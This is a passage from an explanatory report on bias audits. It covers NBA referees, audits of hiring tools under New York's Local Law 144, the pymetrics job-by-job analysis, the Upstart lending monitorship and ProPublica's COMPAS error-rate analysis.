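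The timing is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than those figures make it look. The drop is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.48 to a rise of 0.02. The study also had no comparison group of referees who had not heard the news.

Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations. Of the 66 referees who worked regularly before the publicity, 55 continued afterwards. Those who left had been no more biased than the rest, and the newcomers were no less biased. The share of racially mixed crews hardly changed after 2007. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The 2014 paper concludes that individual referees probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The abstract of the published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious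 and also mentions pressure from the league and changes in how players behaved.

The league had disputed the original finding. According to Bleacher Report's *Previously Established Racial Bias in NBA Officiating Has Vanished, Study Says*, Wolfers said that the league's own study agreed with his. If so, publicity may have changed referees' decisions even while the league denied the problem.

The improvement did not last. In *Revisiting Racial Bias in NBA Refereeing*, Pipke (2025) used data from 1988 to 2025 and replicated the original results. The bias was largely absent from 2007 to 2014, returned from 2015 to 2019, and disappeared again from 2020. It was also lower in places and on days with more Black Lives Matter protests. Pipke considers this consistent with awareness reducing bias, though it is only a correlation. If he is right, one burst of publicity reduces bias for some years before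 the effect wears off.

Counting only the fouls that referees call may also miss some of their bias. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, found no racial bias in the fouls that NBA referees called, but found that referees favoured players of their own race when they failed to call a foul. An auditor could similarly miss discrimination by checking only the applications that a lender refused and ignoring the weak ones that it approved.

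Publicity can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, studied the WNBA, the women's league, which had its own referees. They found no significant racial bias from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 to 2010, after the news about the men's league, referees called fewer fouls on players of a different race, which suggests that they were overcompensating. From 2011 to 2014, the pattern returned to its earlier level. An employer that treats applicants alike could react similarly to a scandal at a competitor, and favouring one group to avoid looking biased may itself be disparate treatment.

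Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately would have worked as well. This matters for an auditor who can only advise a deployer. The answer may depend on whether the referees changed because they learned something about themselves or because millions of people were watching.

A referee who reads about his bias can change how he calls the next game, but a screening model keeps producing the same scores until someone changes it. Publicity therefore has to influence the deployer's managers, or the customers and regulators they worry about. Once corrected, the model will not become biased again just because press coverage stops, although retraining it on new data could bring the bias back.

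## Hiring tools: what mandated, paid and independent audits found

Employers in New York City must have some of their hiring software audited for bias, but they choose and pay the auditors themselves, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial. One vendor, pymetrics, has had its software examined in an in-house study, an audit it paid for and an independent audit, so the three sets of findings can be compared.

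### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York rule comes from the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe in *Null Compliance* as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the department's *AEDT FAQ*.

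An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to decide whom to hire or promote must hire an independent auditor to test it every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Apart from the fee, the auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must tell candidates they can ask for a different selection process. But Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

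The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. The law does not cover age or disability, so an audit under it would not test the age claims against Workday. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

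DCWP's rules limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each has to get an audit. An employer that uses the same software but gives the score 30% and an interview 40% does not, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

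The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. Employers that skip the audit or the notices face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These fines are the same whether or not the employer discriminates, so they do not directly deter discrimination.

A published ratio could still have indirect effects, but only if someone finds the report. Applicants might avoid employers with bad figures, employers might choose fairer software to attract applicants, and the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the ban on discrimination itself, might investigate.

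### Few employers posted an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The remaining employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs is exempt. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. An employer could also have carried out an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues can measure how many employers visibly complied but not how many failed to comply. They call this "null compliance".

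It also weakens the pressure to disclose. In the earlier example, every employer had an impact ratio to publish, so a regulator could take silence as a sign of the worst one. In New York, an employer may be silent because it has no covered tool. If 80 of 100 silent employers have none, anyone who assumes the worst about all 100 will be wrong about at least 80, and the few with something to hide will be hard to tell apart from the rest.

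Employers with bad results also have a good reason not to publish them. The city could collect at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish their results under a local law. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8.

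### What the published reports contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed every report the team could find up to early November 2024. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that has criticised the law's auditing standards, so this team is probably the closest to adversarial of those who have examined these audits. The city keeps no public collection of the reports, and the search took hundreds of hours. The team found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires an audit every year, but of 25 reports from 2023, the team could find 2024 successors for only 13.

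Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8, because each audit lists many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some may be noise from small groups.

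So New York's auditors do not simply suppress bad figures the way many auditors in Gujarat did. They have less reason to, since a low ratio carries no fine. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated audits to check the figures, but Gerchick and colleagues could not do this because they had only the published numbers.

Some of the figures have little to do with real applicants. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and auditors used it in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

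Even an audit based on real data may include few or no records from the employer that posts it, because an auditor can pool records from many employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to contain results from the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit used, and in 62% of audits they couldn't tell which jobs it covered.

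Missing data on race and sex cause more trouble. In 83% of audits, the auditor lacked this information for some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom $s$ were selected, and $x$ applicants did not give their race, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

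Both limits assume that everyone with missing data belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they were all selected. For example, if an employer selected 50 of 100 known Black applicants and 55% of the most-selected group, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.91. If another 40 applicants did not give their race, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.17.

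When Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the published ratios, 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the others, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. Both percentages count ratios that could have been below 0.8, so they don't estimate how many employers discriminate.

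Some auditors and vendors were much more confident. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

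According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. These findings don't establish whether any of the companies, with or without potential violations, discriminated.

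The city took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, outsiders with no power over employers. Those lists could include only companies that had published something, so an employer that posted a flawed audit was more likely to attract the city's attention than one that posted nothing, even though the law was meant to encourage disclosure.

Otherwise, the city mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would know enough to complain.

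The Comptroller concluded that DCWP has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power. The Comptroller is probably right, since DCWP blamed limited resources in its reply and did not claim that it lacked the power.

DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

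The agency has since changed leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a more aggressive DCWP under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. It is unclear whether any of this has led to a penalty under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare, with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problem.

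### Pymetrics examines itself and pays for an audit

Pymetrics sold a service that screened job applicants using 12 or 16 short computer games, which measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard version it recommended anyone above 0.5. The model did not use race or sex, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before a client used it.

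Two examinations supported the company's claim that this worked. In 2021, pymetrics funded an audit by Christo Wilson and other researchers, who inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact, the term US regulators use for a selection-rate gap large enough to deserve scrutiny. The company's own study, which appeared in 2023, compared the selection rates of many demographic groups across all applications and found no adverse impact under US guidelines. At least two of the audit's eight authors also co-wrote that study.

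Both findings seem to have been correct, but neither meant that the models were free of adverse impact once clients were using them. An audit of how a company trains its models cannot show who will apply or how those applicants will score. The company's own study used real applicants, but it pooled them across all jobs and employers.

### Four million applications, job by job

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When they pooled the data, they got much the same result as the company had, but when they analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact, mostly against Black and Asian applicants.

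| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled rate divided by White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8. Yet 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

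Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be a plausible accident. For the second condition, they calculated

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates of the group and of the most-selected group, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate of both together. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

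With hundreds of positions to test, that standard would produce many false alarms. It flagged 136 positions for Black applicants, so the researchers applied a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions, which left the 82 in the table. The comparison with the most-selected group may still exaggerate some gaps, because a group can have the highest selection rate at a position partly by luck. But luck could hardly explain the overall pattern, because it should have affected Hispanic applicants about as often as Black applicants, nearly as many of whom reported their race, and only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

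### How pooling hides a gap

Besides creating a false gap, as in the earlier example of two employers, pooling can hide a real one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary of their work, asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

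| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Impact ratio for White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and $|z|$ is about 2.8 for both, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pooled rates are exactly equal, but a Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit from the higher selection rate for Black applicants to the warehouse job.

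In the pymetrics data, though, dilution probably mattered more than opposite gaps cancelling out. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so there were few large gaps to offset those against Black applicants. At the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, their recommendation rate averaged 29 percentage points below that of the most-recommended group. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications, so the gap averages out at about 7.5 points across all their applications. With a White recommendation rate of 58.3%, the pooled gap would have to exceed 11.7 points to break the four-fifths rule. The pooled data could therefore pass the rule even if Black and White applicants did equally well at all other positions.

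If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended as often as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

US guidelines already apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, because they are meant to identify individual employers that discriminate. But New York's official example of an audit based on a vendor's data appears to combine the records of all the vendor's clients, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An auditor who followed that example with pymetrics's data could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and complied with the law.

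### What the numbers leave open

Adverse impact does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law, because the job may justify the test. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have performed, so they could not assess that defence or whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap. They also did not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations, so they assumed that a negative one usually meant rejection. This is reasonable when a position attracts 2,400 applications on average.

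Most applicants did not report their race, and the researchers could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it. They therefore expect their count to be too low.

The evidence is not enough to support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias". The researchers didn't know whom the same employers would have picked without the software, and human recruiters might have been fairer or less fair. The paper also reports that 31% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. The summary gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications.

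The study also measured how often the same person was rejected everywhere they applied, which impact ratios don't show. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time. At every number of applications, the share rejected everywhere was higher than it would have been if the decisions had been independent. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs, so one poor set of results could count against someone at several companies. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. When the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so people whom the software kept rejecting might have succeeded elsewhere.

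### Independent but not opposed

The three examinations of pymetrics reached different conclusions mainly because they used different data and grouped it differently. Pymetrics had all the records and could have done the job-by-job analysis itself. It had little reason to, because the pooled result was good for business and US clients might have had to act on job-by-job results. Bommasani and colleagues had no such reasons to avoid the analysis.

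The researchers were not adversaries of pymetrics, however. They got the data under an agreement that gave the company 30 days to review the paper and let it remove confidential information, but not block or rewrite the findings. Its staff also helped them understand the records. Academics gain from a striking result, but these researchers would have had a publishable study even if they had found no racial gap, because they also studied whether the same people were rejected everywhere.

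An auditor who gained only from finding discrimination could have made the same calculations but led with the 136 positions that failed the ordinary test, or 17.6% of those tested, instead of the 82 flagged by the stricter one. Bommasani and colleagues report both figures and say that the larger may matter too, because regulators can choose to investigate a single employer. A court would want both, but a reader who saw only that auditor's account would be less well informed.

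Pymetrics also probably would not have given its records to such an auditor. Gerchick and colleagues, who were closer to that role, could use only what employers had posted. They could show that the audits were poor, but not whether any particular employer's tool was discriminatory. Bommasani and colleagues worry that even their own study may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers. If vendors had to hand over the records, an auditor would no longer need their goodwill and would lose less by opposing them.

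The pymetrics case therefore supports giving auditors independence and access to real outcomes. It doesn't show what an adversarial auditor would have added, because none examined the same data.

### Whether anyone changed their decisions

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues compared the audits from 2023 and 2024 where they had both, but the reports did not give version numbers or otherwise show whether a tool had changed substantially. So a better ratio could mean that the vendor had fixed its model, that different people had applied, or that the auditor had used different data.

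The pymetrics study came too late to help the applicants it covered. Its records end in December 2022, four months after another company bought pymetrics, and its findings appeared in 2026. The paper does not name the 156 employers, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to find out whether a particular job had a problem.

Fixing most of the problem might have required little work, because fewer than a quarter of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants (about 19 of 82) accounted for 80% of the affected applications. The data agreement gave pymetrics advance notice of negative findings so that it could start fixing them and have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes no such efforts.

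## Lending and sentencing: what outside critics changed

No adversary of pymetrics examined its records, but critics of two other companies achieved more. In 2020 an advocacy group challenged Upstart, an online lending company, which then paid for more than three years of independent monitoring. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published error rates for COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica did this without help from the company that sells the score.

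### Three graduates ask for a loan

Upstart runs a platform through which banks lend to consumers. Its machine-learning model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early, using education as well as credit history. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center warned in *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020) that lenders' use of education data could cost some borrowers thousands of dollars.

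The Center's researchers had requested quotes from Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. Every applicant was a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree and the same job, income and savings, and only the college changed. According to Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that later became Upstart's monitor, a Howard University graduate would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a New York University graduate, and a New Mexico State University graduate would have paid $1,724 more. Howard is a historically Black institution, and New Mexico State is a Hispanic-serving institution.

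Upstart replied that the Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months using one person's credit report, and that changes in the report and in the model explained about half of the differences. It also said that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. The Center denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that period, and Relman Colfax did not take a side.

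Even by Upstart's account, about $1,750 of the Howard gap remained. But the test, like an audit study with paired applications, could show only that the choice of college affected the price, not how Black applicants as a group fared.

Upstart itself provided better evidence. When Democratic members of the Senate Banking Committee wrote to it and other lenders, Upstart replied that it grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, pointed out that this placed more than 95% of historically Black colleges in the bottom half of Upstart's rankings. The senators also asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, for guidance, examinations and, where appropriate, enforcement investigations, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2020).

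Upstart stopped using test scores and began grouping colleges by what their graduates earn. It also adjusted for the difference in earnings between minority-serving colleges, where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group, and other colleges. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at other colleges. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart would treat it like another college whose graduates earn $55,000.

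This is the clearest change the critics obtained. Upstart made it before any monitor had examined the model and describes it as voluntary. Its effect on borrowers is unknown because the monitor tested only the version that already included it.

### What each side promised

On December 1, 2020, Upstart and the two critics that had forced the audit signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The agreement assigned the audit to Relman Colfax, as a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor", rather than to the critics.

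Upstart paid the monitor, much as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors under the old system. Unlike those factories, Upstart could not choose the monitor alone, dismiss it without good cause, or make its fee depend on the findings. Total costs could not exceed $1.75 million. If they passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties would negotiate ways to reduce them, possibly by cutting the number of reports. The original schedule had seven periodic reports by October 2023, but the monitor published only three after its initial report, the last in March 2024.

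Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the critics promised not to sue the company under the main credit and housing discrimination laws while the agreement lasted. They also withdrew a request for information and agreed not to disparage the regulator's "no-action letter" to Upstart. In that letter, the regulator said it did not currently intend to take enforcement action over the model.

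If Upstart refused a recommendation, the critics could end the agreement and regain their right to sue. Neither side could ask a court to enforce the agreement, except to keep confidential reports secret. In inspection game terms, the penalty for refusing was therefore the expected cost of a lawsuit the critics might never bring.

### What the monitor could see

Relman Colfax worked with the analytics firm Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin, and its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes their methods. Upstart's model estimates an applicant's risk, and a pricing engine turns the estimate into an interest rate. Upstart then declines anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum.

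The team built a copy of the risk model, tested changes on it, and retrained promising versions inside Upstart's systems. It had much better access than the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' theory, who sees only a short summary of a lender's model.

The team still had to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. If someone was equally likely to be Black or white, the team counted half of that person in each group. During its first tests for proxies, it saw generic labels instead of the variables' real names. It did not examine marketing, and it excluded applicants whom no partner bank would consider. It also could not find out whether the people Upstart had turned down would have repaid, because they never got the loans.

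### A gap of unknown size

In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. The monitor used 90% as its threshold instead of the four-fifths rule's 80%, partly because modellers can predict how a change to an automated model will affect each group. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but it was more than 90% of the men's rate. Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold for concern.

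The agreement prevented the monitor from publishing specific test results, so readers could not tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was, say, 0.89 or 0.60. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to reveal more about their hiring software than Upstart revealed about its lending model.

Upstart's own analyses for that quarter also put only Black applicants below the monitor's threshold. But Upstart said none of its tests had found unlawful discrimination, and a gap in approval rates alone does not prove it.

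Upstart preferred to compare its model with a traditional one. It had told the regulator that its model approved 27% more applicants, with increases of between 23% and 29% for every group it tested. The regulator did not replicate this analysis. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about the gap between groups. If approval rates of 20% and 25% both rise by 27%, they become 25.4% and 31.8%, and the ratio is still 0.8.

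The monitor also looked for variables that might stand in for race. A simple model that used all of Upstart's variables predicted borrowers' race only slightly better than one based only on each group's share of borrowers, scoring 0.495 against 0.434 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No single variable looked like a close proxy, but the test could not rule out that Upstart's model combined several variables into one.

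### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Even if a model serves a legitimate business need, its disparate impact can be unlawful when a less harmful alternative would also meet that need. The monitor assumed that Upstart's model met such a need and searched for an alternative by dropping variables and changing settings. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the team compares two candidates with the existing model:

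| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (points on Upstart's scale) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, amount undisclosed | At least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which the monitor knew was untrue. Upstart itself would have earned more in fees under either alternative, because more people would have taken loans. But it depends on banks and investors, who could take their money elsewhere if returns fell.

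The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended a procedure for finding and choosing fairer models in future. It and Upstart disagreed about how to judge a fairer model's accuracy.

Both start by splitting the data into parts, training a model on most of them and measuring its errors on the part left out. With invented figures, the results might be:

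| Part left out | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,016 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

Upstart compares the two models part by part. The fairer model does worse on every part by almost the same amount, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate and reject it. The monitor looks at the uncertainty in the existing model's average, which has a standard error of about 7 points, so an average between 993 and 1,007 would be unsurprising. The fairer model's average of 1,005 falls inside that range, so the monitor would accept it.

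Upstart's method is better at identifying the more accurate model. The monitor's range also depends on how finely the analyst divides the data. The range was 10 points with the data in five parts and about 5 points with fifteen, so Model 2, at 4.8, only just qualified under the narrower range. Dividing the data further could have excluded it even though neither model had changed.

But a court would have to decide whether the difference matters to the business, and even a consistent difference can be trivial. In one experiment, the monitor trained a fairer model that did 8.9 points worse than a baseline on data from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The monitor had used some later data to choose which variables to drop, which may have affected the result. Model 2 also predicted default essentially as well as Upstart's model.

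Upstart's standard, which accepts no loss of accuracy, is also hard to meet in practice. The company has tuned its existing model to minimise this error, so almost any fairer model will do slightly worse. A lender using this standard can search for alternatives before every update and hardly ever adopt one.

### What Upstart adopted and refused

The last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), lists many changes. Upstart improved the disparate impact tests it ran before each model update and began searching for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio was below 0.90. It adopted the monitor's test for proxies and further limited how much certain variables could distinguish applicants aged 62 or over from younger ones. It developed a new search method that uses a second model to help reduce disparities in the first, but planned to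 use it for disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80.

Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy. It said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart also proposed a programme that would offer lower rates to some disadvantaged groups if its partner banks agreed. The monitor and the critics declined to collaborate on it.

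The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) announced the end of monitoring "amid impasse". The critics were free to sue, but Upstart no longer had to keep the monitor's recommendations in place. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had conceded that a court might side with Upstart on accuracy, which made a lawsuit less of a threat. A 2026 federal credit rule has since weakened the disparate impact claims that threat relied on.

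Upstart called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge" and said it was working to improve its models, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. The monitor's reports show that Upstart changed its procedures, but not that more Black applicants got loans as a result.

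### How ProPublica audited COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) reported that COMPAS, software used across the United States to predict future criminals, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, a private company now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, which gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10.

Florida's strong open-records laws let ProPublica obtain COMPAS scores without Northpointe's cooperation. The sheriff of Broward County handed over the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly for decisions about pretrial release. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of 400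 matches.

Their main comparison included only people they could follow for two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they published.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
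| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and among those who did, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often.

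Northpointe replied that a given score indicated the same risk for both groups. The last row largely supports this. About 60% of the people COMPAS flagged in each group were rearrested.

### Why both sides could be right

The share of flagged people who reoffend is the score's positive predictive value, or PPV. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If $r$ is the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, then

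$$\text{FPR} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation soon after the dispute began. It follows from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000 and a score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
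| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

In both groups, three of every five flagged people reoffend, so the score means the same thing for each. But the first group has more reoffenders to flag, and every three correct flags come with two false alarms. The first group therefore has more false alarms and fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of those people are wrongly flagged.

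Equalising the error rates would instead make being flagged imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. If the false positive rate were 0.2 and the false negative rate 0.4 in both groups, 75% of flagged people would reoffend in the first group and 56% in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect score that catches some reoffenders cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

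The difference in reoffending rates explains only part of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the higher base rate among Black defendants would have produced a false-positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate was 45%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

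*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflated the base rates and the positive predictive values. It hardly affected the false-positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend, or the false-negative rate, which depends only on those who did. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction.

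A more basic objection to both sides is that they counted arrests rather than crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the data exaggerate Black defendants' base rate. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk that a Black defendant will commit a crime. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised a similar concern about another risk score.

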